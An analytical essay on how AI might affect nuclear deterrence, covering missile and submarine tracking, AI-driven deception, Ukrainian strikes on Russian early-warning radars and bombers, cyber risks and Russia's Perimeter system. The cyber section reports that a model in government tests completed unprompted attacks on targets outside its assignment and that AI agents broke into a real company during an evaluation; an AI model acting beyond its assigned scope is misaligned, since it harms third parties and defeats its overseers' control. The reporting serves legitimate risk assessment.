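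Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor comparison. The United States had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, the aircraft carried conventional bombs, and a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. Iraqi crews also received orders by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept.

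Russia could copy the Iraqi method, but a launcher that waits by a telephone line is less mobile, and an attack that cut the line would leave the crew without orders. Russia could instead let crews fire without further permission, but that would create other dangers. A mobile force therefore has to balance hiding from the enemy against staying in contact with its commanders.

The technology for finding mobile missiles has improved since 1991. Long and Green describe stealth drones, ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, and a system developed in Iraq that combined intercepts from satellites, aircraft and ground antennas to locate phone calls in real time. These methods worked best where American forces controlled the air or had people on the ground. Someone would have to place the sensors beside Siberian roads, and a drone over central Russia would have to get past air defences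 much stronger than any in Iraq.

### What do the two sides disagree about?

Some people who do not favour counterforce are also concerned about these technologies. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), by Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argues that enormous numbers of sensors, combined with analysis of their data, could let an adversary reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. Lieber and Press say in the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that hiding is harder than ever, but that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

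Horowitz thinks an attack would probably fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a very large country, send the locations to its weapons, and hit the launchers before they moved. He says so much could go wrong, especially if the target country was trying to hide its launchers, that a government would hesitate to attack. He makes an exception for a surprise attack in peacetime, when the target country makes little effort to hide them.

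Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Lieber and Press mainly describe a trend, while Horowitz asks whether an attacker could complete a disarming strike. Hiding can become harder every year without becoming hard enough to make such a strike sensible. A given improvement in tracking also threatens a country with 20 mobile launchers and no missile submarines much more than it threatens Russia. Bracken wrote in 2020 that the United States was developing these methods to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and other places, but some of the software would also work on images of Russia.

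Press warns against judging each sensor separately. Critics often show that a new satellite or drone could not find mobile missiles or submarines alone, but Americans tracking these weapons have always combined several kinds of sensor and spent years learning an enemy's habits. This is a good reply to those who dismiss tracking because of gaps between satellite passes. It does not answer Horowitz's point about the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it, which better sensors cannot remove.

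### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Light and radar do not travel far through seawater, so submarine hunters depend mainly on sound. Sound travels more slowly as water gets colder with depth, then faster as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between and can stay trapped there for hundreds of miles. During the Cold War, the US Navy used this layer to detect loud Soviet submarines with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. The network could not locate them precisely enough for an attack, so the Navy used its detections to decide where American submarines and patrol aircraft should search.

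Geography made Soviet submarines much easier to find. Their early missiles had short ranges, so boats from the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to get within range of American targets. American submarines waited there and sometimes followed a Soviet boat for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the boats they were following. Lieber and Press write that in some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

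The Soviet Union found a partial answer in the 1970s with its new Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines there, and the sea was too shallow for SOSUS to work well. Russia still uses this approach. Even so, Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the US Navy could identify each Soviet boat and had American submarines following those at sea. Long and Green quote him as saying the navy could do "something quite serious" to that force at very short notice. His recollection shows how confident a well-informed commander was when most outside experts thought submarines were almost impossible to find, though it doesn't prove that an attack would have succeeded.

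AI could help find submarines by picking out fainter sounds. Suppose an underwater sensor can hear a quiet submarine up to 5 km away. Each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, so covering the Barents Sea's roughly 1.4 million square kilometres would take almost 18,000 sensors. If better software doubled the range, about 4,500 would be enough. But if sound weakens with the square of distance, the software would have to recognise a signal only a quarter as strong. If the sensors could hear an even quieter submarine only within 1 km, covering the sea would take nearly 450,000 of them.

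A barrier takes far fewer sensors than covering a whole area. If each sensor could detect submarines up to 5 km away, a 1,000-km line would need about 100, and the exit from a naval base is much narrower. Russia's missile submarines use only a few bases, so an attacker might detect them leaving port. It would then have to follow them, and underwater drones have serious limits here because the power needed to move through water rises roughly with the cube of speed. A drone that doubles its speed uses about eight times the power and four times the energy per kilometre, while a nuclear-powered submarine can keep going for months.

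Drones tracking a submarine would also struggle to communicate. Ordinary radio does not work underwater, and sound carries little data and takes more than a minute to travel 100 km. A drone that surfaces to report may lose the submarine, and one that sends out sonar pulses reveals itself. Horowitz concludes that real-time tracking would require advances in batteries and miniaturised electronics as well as in AI. This would apply even to British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints.

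Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) argue in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were in danger. That leaves open whether Russia's submarines are vulnerable, since they have usually been noisier and the US Navy has long experience tracking them.

Russia also has less room for error with submarines than with mobile launchers because it has so few. If three were at sea and an attack had a 90% chance of sinking each, the chance of sinking all three would be 73%. With eight at sea, the chance of sinking them all would be 43%. To destroy every target, an attacker therefore needs a much lower success rate per target than it would against 100 launchers. However, a single surviving submarine would carry about 64 warheads on average. Press warns that a new method of detection could turn submarines from the safest part of an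 arsenal into the most vulnerable without their owner noticing.

A paper from OpenAI describes a more radical change. If AI made undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030, the next ten years would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. By the end of that period, the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would still not have deployed for the first time. The tenfold speed-up is a premise for discussion, not a forecast. Faster research could also make submarines quieter, and a navy would still have to build the new sensors and lay them in waters that Russia patrols.

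### Using AI to hide

Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable, partly because it can also help a country deceive its enemy. Geist calls systems built for this purpose "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz's review of the book (2025) describes them as combinations of AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. The Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with the fear that AI will make a disarming strike possible.

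A mobile missile force might start its deception with dummy launchers that look real to cameras and radar. An analyst who also monitored radio traffic would notice if a dummy never contacted its fuel tanker, so an AI system could generate the missing messages. Suppose Russia hid 100 real launchers among 400 convincing dummies. An attacker that needed five warheads for each target would have to use 2,500 instead of 500. Software that recognised most of the dummies would reduce that number, but any real launcher it mistook for a dummy would not be attacked.

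Press accepts that early image-recognition programs were easy to fool. But he expects such programs to improve as they train on more examples of launchers and submarines, because machine learning is best at finding faint patterns in noisy data. Russia would also have trouble testing its dummies, since it cannot try them on the secret software that American analysts use. The analysts cannot fully test the software either, because they can try it on launchers they have already identified but cannot count the ones it has missed.

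This uncertainty probably makes an attack less likely, because an attacker needs to be confident of success. It does less to reassure the defender. Press notes that even people who doubt that AI can find hidden forces concede that those who operate nuclear weapons will be less sure their forces can survive.

Both sides will keep changing their countermeasures. Lieber himself told Inside Science that North Korea would find an answer to any technology the United States developed, and Russia has far more resources than North Korea. One Russian answer may be Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) suggests that Russia could launch it early in a crisis and keep it in the air so an attacker could not destroy it on the ground. But infrared satellites might detect its booster rockets and help radars track it,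 and an early launch could look like the start of a Russian attack. Spending the money on more launcher patrols would be safer.

### What is possible now, and what could change

If Russia did not launch first, a surprise American attack could at present probably destroy most of its silos and many of its launchers in garrison and submarines in port. It might also destroy some of the forces on patrol. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a truly successful disarming strike as nearly impossible. Secret programmes may have achieved more than the public record shows, but the attacker would still have to find nearly all of Russia's nuclear forces and, despite the missiles' flight time, hit them before Russia could fire.

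Several developments could make Russia's forces easier to find and hit. If radar satellites passed overhead every two minutes, a launcher could move only 1.3 km between passes, and AI could link the sightings into a nearly continuous track. The delay between sighting and strike would matter less if fast weapons could accept new coordinates in flight or wait close to their targets. Press reports that even sceptics expected quantum sensors, some of which might help detect submarines, to be fairly mature by about 2033. Horowitz agrees that the danger would grow if AI and the technologies it depends on advanced faster than most experts assume.

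Moscow may worry about its arsenal before the physical evidence justifies it. If an American strike had a 3% chance of complete success, Russia would retaliate in the other 97% of cases, a risk no sane American president would accept. A Russian planner could still find a 3% chance of losing the entire arsenal intolerable, and might doubt that Washington would judge the odds correctly. Recent Israeli and Ukrainian strikes on other strategic forces add to the worry. The CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that these strikes show survival is becoming harder, although they hit exposed targets rather than hidden launchers.

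Satellites cannot show how good American tracking software is, so Moscow has to rely partly on spies. During the Cold War, it learned about the threat to its submarines partly from a spy ring inside the US Navy, and Long and Green report that Soviet behaviour suggests Moscow took the threat seriously. Another leak, or an American submarine turning up where Russia thought its own boats were hidden, could suddenly change Moscow's estimate of American capabilities, even if they had not changed for years.

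## Can drones and cyberattacks threaten nuclear forces and their command?

An attacker that cannot find Russia's hidden missiles might still damage the radars that warn of an attack or the links that carry the order to fire. Cheap drones have hit Russian early-warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers, although Russia kept its ability to retaliate. There is much less evidence about cyberattacks, because a government that had broken into a nuclear command network would try to keep the breach secret.

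### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, bases or networks, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) give several examples in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*. Russia's early-warning radars also track satellites, and its strategic bombers share bases with other aircraft. In both Russia and the United States, submarines that carry nuclear weapons share some ports with submarines that don't.

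In a war over the Baltic states, the United States might destroy a Russian early-warning radar to stop it from helping Russia target American satellites. Moscow might mistake this for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear first strike. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks". He thinks NATO's small forces in the Baltic states make such attacks more likely, because the alliance would probably have to strike deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements to arrive.

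Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which an attack on shared systems could lead to nuclear war:

- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears losing its nuclear forces and prepares to use them first.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim takes a conventional attack as a sign that a nuclear one is about to follow, even if it is confident that it could retaliate.
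- **The damage-limitation window.** The United States plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. If Russia began hitting the satellites this would require, Washington might act before it lost the chance.

The third mechanism could operate even if the American plan would fail. In a later preface, Acton wrote that the United States could not deprive Russia of its ability to retaliate, but that leaders might cling to the option of trying because they did not understand how badly it would probably go.

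Acton and colleagues write that if Russia feared for its nuclear forces, it might disperse mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats, and the United States could mistake any of these for preparations to attack. If the United States attacked Russia's early-warning satellites, Russia might start the launch sequence for its ICBMs so that it could fire them almost at once if its radars failed or detected an attack. In extreme circumstances, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

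AI could make incidental attacks more common by giving commanders more targets. Software that searches for air-defence radars might also select an early-warning radar, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day might not notice. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats the role of humans as one of three main factors in how risky a military use of AI is. Taking people off the front line can also make commanders bolder. Acton and colleagues expect navies to use underwater drones more aggressively than crewed submarines because no crew would be at risk.

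Russian and Chinese experts generally don't regard accidental escalation as a serious risk. Acton and colleagues argue that this belief makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who dismiss the danger do less to prevent it and may assume the worst when something ambiguous happens. But Russian experts may expect their own leaders to be cautious, and the war in Ukraine provides some evidence of that caution.

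### The attacks on early-warning radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations that would warn Russia of a nuclear attack. The first attack, on the night of 22–23 May, hit Armavir, east of Crimea. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of its two radars, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). The second, on 26 May, targeted a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. Even slight damage can put such a radar out of action for a long time because the antennas are fragile, according to *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (The War Zone, 2024).

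Ukrainian officials said the radars tracked their drones and missiles in southern Ukraine. James Acton's calculations make this doubtful. Because of the Earth's curvature, a ground-level radar cannot detect a drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres from more than about 40 km away, but it could in principle detect a ballistic missile at an altitude of 50 km from about 900 km away. The Armavir radar could therefore have detected some of the American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea, but few drones. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) adds that ATACMS had little trouble getting through while the radar was working. He sees no direct military benefit in attacking the Orsk radar, which covers the Middle East and western China.

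AI probably mattered little in these attacks, because a drone can fly to a building's coordinates without recognising the building. AI might still have helped the drones navigate despite jamming. Ukraine's long-range Liutyi drone uses AI to navigate when Russia interferes with satellite signals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine flew drones almost to the Urals* (2026). However, it is unclear which drones attacked the radars.

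Washington said it had neither encouraged nor enabled Ukrainian strikes outside Ukraine, and it complained to Kyiv about the strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations. *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a Washington Post report carried by Anchorage Daily News, quotes a US official who said Russia could think it had "a diminished ability to detect early nuclear activity against it". Moscow had some reason to doubt that Washington was uninvolved. According to a leaked American document described in the same report, US officials had learned of planned Ukrainian attacks on Moscow in early 2023 and persuaded Kyiv to call them off.

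Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, was the first Russian official to acknowledge the strikes, speculating on 25 May that the United States might have directed the operation. Ryabkov did not comment until 3 June, when he said that Russia's answer might be "asymmetrical" and that the United States would "feel the consequences", according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing TASS. When a reporter asked whether the response could reduce America's strategic forces, he said it would be irresponsible to speculate, according to Interfax's *Moscow extremely careful about strategic parity with U.S*. Russia was holding a tactical nuclear exercise at the time, but had announced it earlier in May and started it before the first strike.

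Acton thought the strikes probably did little harm to Russia's warning network, because other sensors partly overlap with the damaged ones. But Moscow could not assume that Ukraine would stop at two radars. The radars also matter more if Russia's early-warning satellites are failing. In December 2025 the arms control expert Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one appeared to be operational, though he soon added that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Without satellites, Russia would lose roughly the first ten minutes of warning of an ICBM attack and would have no independent way to check whether a radar alarm was false.

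### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had hidden in wooden cabins on lorries and driven close to the runways. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. At Olenegorsk in the Arctic, Janes used radar satellite images to identify four destroyed Tu-95MS strategic bombers and a destroyed transport plane, and thought two Tu-22M3 bombers might be damaged. The Russian defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire. Ryabkov said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them.

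Video from Olenegorsk shows a drone flying under a Kh-101 cruise missile on a bomber's wing. Russia has fired many of these conventionally armed missiles at Ukraine, but the same bomber can carry the nuclear version, the Kh-102. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to destroy an aircraft that was also part of Russia's nuclear deterrent.

Human pilots did most of the flying. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, while the SBU said some drones lost their signal, switched to AI and continued along a planned route. Smuggling the drones mattered more than AI, because it brought drones with a range of a few dozen kilometres within reach of bases deep inside Russia.

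The White House said Ukraine had not told Donald Trump about Operation Spider's Web in advance. Trump spoke to Vladimir Putin on 4 June and reported that Putin had said "very strongly" that he would have to respond. Two nights later Russia fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities. The Russian defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian terrorism. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider's Web yet to come* (2025) reported that American officials expected further retaliation, and that one warned of a "vicious and unrelenting" attack. Russia used only conventional weapons in its retaliation.

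The loss of several bombers hurt Russia's air campaign more than its nuclear deterrent. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia's missiles could still have carried about 1,600 of its roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads.

The same method would work less well against missiles. A small explosive can set fire to a fueled bomber but will not break the heavy lid of a missile silo. It might disable a mobile launcher parked in the open if an attacker could get drones close enough. American bombers face a similar threat because the United States also keeps them at a few well-known bases.

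### Did the attacks meet Russia's conditions for nuclear use?

Russia replaced its nuclear doctrine between the two operations, so different rules applied to them.

| Condition | Radar strikes (2020 doctrine) | Spider's Web (2024 doctrine) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on sites whose loss would disrupt the nuclear response | Arguably met, although most of the warning network still worked | Arguable, because bombers are part of the nuclear forces but missiles and submarines could still retaliate |
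| Massive air or drone attack across the border | Not yet in the doctrine | Not met on a literal reading, because the drones took off inside Russia |
| Conventional attack that endangers the state | Not met, because the attack had to threaten the state's "very existence" | Hard to argue, because burning aircraft did not critically threaten Russia's sovereignty or territory |

Acton considered the first condition met in the radar case but advised taking it "seriously rather than literally". The doctrine permits Russia to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances but never requires it to. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Eyeball to eyeball* (2024) described Moscow as "technically able" under the new doctrine to answer a drone attack with nuclear weapons, but Russia did not do so after Spider's Web, which suggests that this permission may mean little in practice.

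Moscow had good reasons not to respond to the attacks on its radars and bombers with nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike on Ukraine would not have repaired the radars or replaced the bombers, and it would have risked war with NATO and the loss of Chinese and Indian support. Russia could already punish Ukraine with conventional missiles. Publicly treating either attack as a threat to its deterrent would also have drawn attention to how poorly it had defended its bases. Acton thought embarrassment explained Moscow's early silence about the radars.

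Two attacks that drew no nuclear response are weak evidence that such attacks are safe. If each had carried a 20% chance of a nuclear response, there would still have been a 64% chance (0.8²) that Russia refrained both times. The real chance was probably far lower, but even a 1% chance per attack would add up to an 18% chance of at least one nuclear response over twenty attacks.

There have been other attacks on sites connected with nuclear forces. UNN's *Ukraine may have crossed Putin's nuclear red line* reported that in spring 2024 drones attacked an over-the-horizon radar at Kovylkino, which helps warn of air and missile attacks. On 21 February 2026 Ukraine fired cruise missiles at the Votkinsk plant. The plant makes Yars ICBMs, Bulava submarine missiles and the shorter-range Iskanders that Russia fires at Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just hit Russia's missile test site,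 drone factory and arsenal*. The attack could slow the replacement of Russian missiles but would not stop Russia from launching the ones it has. Teslova (2026), in *At least 3 injured, including 1 seriously, in Ukraine missile strike*, reported that Ukraine claimed a strike on a space communications centre near Moscow in June 2026. It is unclear whether the centre has any nuclear role.

None of these attacks tests Acton's main argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so could not follow a strike on a radar with a nuclear first strike. If American missiles had hit Armavir during a war between Russia and NATO, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether hundreds of nuclear warheads were about to follow. The Ukrainian cases show that Russia can tolerate some damage to its nuclear forces when it doesn't think a disarming attack is coming, but they provide little evidence of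 how it would respond if it expected one.

### What AI adds to cyber operations

A cyberattack could also hide a real nuclear attack, create a false warning or block an order. AI models have become much better at the kind of work such cyberattacks would require. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that new models were improving on its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend implied. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules.

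The institute also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unprompted attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, the AI firm Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation, as the testing organisation METR reported the following month.

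These results are weak evidence about whether a model could get into a nuclear command network. A simulated network must contain a route to the target for the test to measure anything, and it usually runs the kind of software that is common in models' training data. Failed attempts also carry no penalty in a simulation. A model that succeeds in 29.2% of independent attempts has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in five, but on a nuclear network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

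Getting into an isolated network is probably harder than moving around inside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in, perhaps with an insider's help, and that its software then has a 90% chance of reaching the right system. Its overall chance of success is 4.5%. A much better AI model that raised the second figure to 99% would raise the overall chance only to 4.95%.

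Isolating a system from the internet still does not guarantee its security. Karasev notes that malicious software reached Iran's nuclear facilities, which were not connected to the internet, probably because somebody carried it in. He also cites reports that Britain's missile submarines used a modified version of Windows XP, a commercial operating system with widely studied flaws. A 2018 American audit found critical weaknesses in almost every major weapons programme that had undergone operational testing since 2012. Officials told the New York Times that these programmes included the new Columbia-class submarine and the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile. AI could help attackers exploit such weaknesses, but it could also help the systems' owners find and repair them.

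AI could also increase the number of possible attackers. Karasev wrote in 2020 that even a small country might become "a great cyber power". He cited an estimate that Stuxnet, the program used against Iran, cost $100 million to develop. If capable models made such work much cheaper, a third country or a criminal group could interfere with a warning system and leave false evidence pointing to Washington. Investigators might need weeks to identify the attacker, while a country that launches on warning has only minutes to decide whether to launch.

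### The fear of hidden access

A government cannot prove that its nuclear network is free of malicious software. Suppose Russian leaders think there is a 20% chance that the United States has hidden access to their network, and they order a search that would find such access half the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 11% (0.1/0.9). An American denial would hardly lower it further, since Washington would deny having access either way. Reports of more capable AI models could raise the probability again even if nobody had broken into the network.

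An attacker also could not be sure that its hidden access would work, because fully testing it would risk discovery and a routine repair might remove it without the attacker knowing. An American president would therefore be reckless to rely on it in a first strike. Stefanovich considers attacks on nuclear command systems, on the ground or in space, the greatest threat, but notes that these systems are well protected and were originally built without any space infrastructure. Older links may therefore still work if newer ones fail.

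Finding malicious software would be most dangerous during a crisis. Acton warned in a 2018 article that code that only collects information can look like code meant to disable a system. A victim might therefore mistake years of ordinary spying for preparations to attack. Disconnecting the affected computers might be the safest technical response, but it could also reduce Russia's warning of an attack when Russia most needed it.

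### What Russia says about American help

Russian officials seem to have said little in public about the new models' cyber abilities. They have complained much more about American help for Ukraine. According to Reuters, Putin said in late May 2024 that Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia with Western weapons would directly involve the West, because they would depend on its satellites, intelligence and military help. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

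AI is already part of American help to Ukraine. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has said that his company is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. He has a commercial reason to say so, and neither the radar strikes nor Spider's Web is known to have used Palantir's software. But if an American program suggested another early-warning radar as a target and Ukraine hit it, American officials would find it harder to persuade Moscow that they had nothing to do with the strike.

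## Would fear of a first strike lead Russia to automate its nuclear command?

Fear of a first strike has already led Moscow to automate part of its nuclear command. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, though, officers in a bunker make the final decision, and Russia has good reasons to keep people in that role. AI is more likely to be used earlier in the process, in software that interprets warnings and advises the people who act on them.

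### How Perimeter works

Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe these steps:

1. Somebody turns the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
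4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too, and passes the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

The order then travels by rocket, since the attack may have destroyed the usual cables and radio masts. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, command missiles would climb about thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving ICBMs, which could launch even if their crews were dead. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) identified the launches as an exercise of Perimeter. The first missile presumably carried the order, and the second launched in response.

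Accounts disagree about how much the system does without people. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed or cut off the top commanders. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a single official with the power to launch, and Beudot puts three duty officers under the Ural Mountains. Horowitz writes that the system first notifies the General Staff and waits for a reply before it passes authority to local commanders. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because "automatic" could refer to what follows the officers' decision, when rockets relay the order without a missile crew. Horowitz notes that the American system also transmitted a launch order automatically once a person had activated it.

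Experts also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. In 1993, Blair believed that it was still on alert and that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. Nobody outside Russia can check how it has changed since then.

### Could a dead hand make a leader more patient?

Perimeter came online in 1985, when the Soviet government believed that Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The article summarises a *Wired* interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said the system's purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who was sure retaliation would follow his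 death had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

Suppose that launching on a false alarm does 100 units of harm, because it starts a nuclear war, and that failing to launch during a real attack adds 50 units to the harm of the attack itself, because the country may lose its chance to retaliate. If the probability that the warning is real is p, the expected harm is 100(1 − p) from launching and 50p from waiting, so launching does less expected harm once p exceeds about 67%. If Perimeter makes retaliation likely anyway, so that waiting through a real attack adds only 10 units, the threshold rises to about 91%.

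Russia's Perimeter system protects the order to fire against an attack on Moscow, command posts or communications, but it does not protect the missiles that would receive the order. If American AI made it possible to find and destroy most of Russia's mobile launchers and submarines, a guaranteed order would reach very few weapons. A Russian government that feared this would gain more from extra patrols and decoys than from more automation.

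Perimeter also avoids one danger of launch on warning, because it waits for explosions that have already happened. But a single event could satisfy both of its conditions. Suppose the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack during a crisis, and the link to the leadership has a one in 100 chance of failing. If the two are independent, both would go wrong in one in 100,000 crises. If whatever triggers the sensors also cuts the link half the time, as an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might, both would go wrong in one in 2,000. The officers in the bunker would then be the only remaining safeguard.

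### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged it an error. According to a speaker on a Lawfare podcast, sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the false alarm. Horowitz writes that Petrov told his superiors the system had malfunctioned, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning on. In both accounts he trusted his own judgement over the system's warning.

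It is uncertain how close this came to war. Schwartz and Horowitz think a report of an attack could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation immediately. The leaders could also have waited for the ground radars, which would have shown no attack.

Petrov might have found the same alarm much harder to dismiss in a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On a quiet day, an officer who puts the chance of an American attack at one in a million should think it about 1% likely after an alarm. If tension has already raised his estimate to one in 100, he should think it about 99% likely after the same alarm. Fear of American AI could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous, even if Russia's warning system stayed the same, by raising officers' estimates before the alarm sounds.

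The Soviet Union also used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on the secret American review of 1990, report that officials selectively fed it data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to the alarm over the Able Archer exercise, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. A modern AI model could repeat this mistake if it were trained on reports by intelligence officers who already expected an attack. Training a model to recognise a nuclear attack is also hard because there are no real examples, so developers have to rely on simulations.

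### Do less secure countries take greater risks?

Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second strike to take the greatest risks with AI, since more confident states have little reason to accept an unreliable system to save a few minutes. He finds some support for this in Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo and a possible uncrewed bomber. The United States, by contrast, planned its new B-21 bomber with a crew. Robin Rand, the general then in charge of American nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop" on nuclear missions. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than Russia or the United States.

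This evidence concerns the weapons that carry warheads more than the system for deciding whether to fire them. Horowitz also attributes Russia's interest partly to its weaker conventional forces, which is a separate concern from losing the ability to retaliate. Some Americans have wanted more automation despite their country's secure submarines. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own "Dead Hand" because faster and stealthier weapons were leaving too little time to respond. They were writing as individuals, and the US government did not adopt the idea.

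Russian statements also count against a strong version of the hypothesis. Russian military language distinguishes "automated" systems, in which machines help people, from "automatic" ones, which work without people. Russian descriptions of nuclear command put it in the first group, with machines collecting data and carrying orders while people make the decisions. Most accounts of Perimeter fit this description, which suggests that the Soviet Union kept officers in the process even when its leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control, although Russia has not joined the formal pledges.

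A command system that is "automated but not automatic" can still rely heavily on machines. An officer who has two minutes to approve a recommendation he cannot check may contribute little to the decision. Horowitz's hypothesis is more convincing as a prediction of such gradual automation than as a prediction that a government will hand the launch decision to a machine.

Governments have strong reasons to keep the final launch decision for themselves. Leaders want to choose whether a war escalates, and armed forces want weapons that work only when ordered to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is ever likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, and that the real danger is AI making people more likely to start a war. An autocrat who distrusted his officers might like a machine that could not disobey him, but he would have to trust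 its programmers and could lose the power to change his mind. ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* presents the opposite case, that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

### Overconfidence, mistrust and calibration

Horowitz divides the adoption of a new technology into three stages. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it deserves questioning, is most dangerous in the first stage, hype. In the second, after some failures, people trust the technology too little, even though it has improved. In the third, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings their expectations into line with its performance.

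In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid than without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also cites the Patriot air-defence missiles that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, after operators trusted the system's false identifications.

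Too much trust in a warning system can outweigh an improvement in the technology. Suppose a system raises one false alarm every 1,000 days, and the officer on duty catches nine out of ten. One then gets past the officer every 10,000 days on average. A new AI system raises a false alarm only every 3,000 days, but the officer has come to trust it and catches just two out of ten. One then gets through every 3,750 days, almost three times as often as before.

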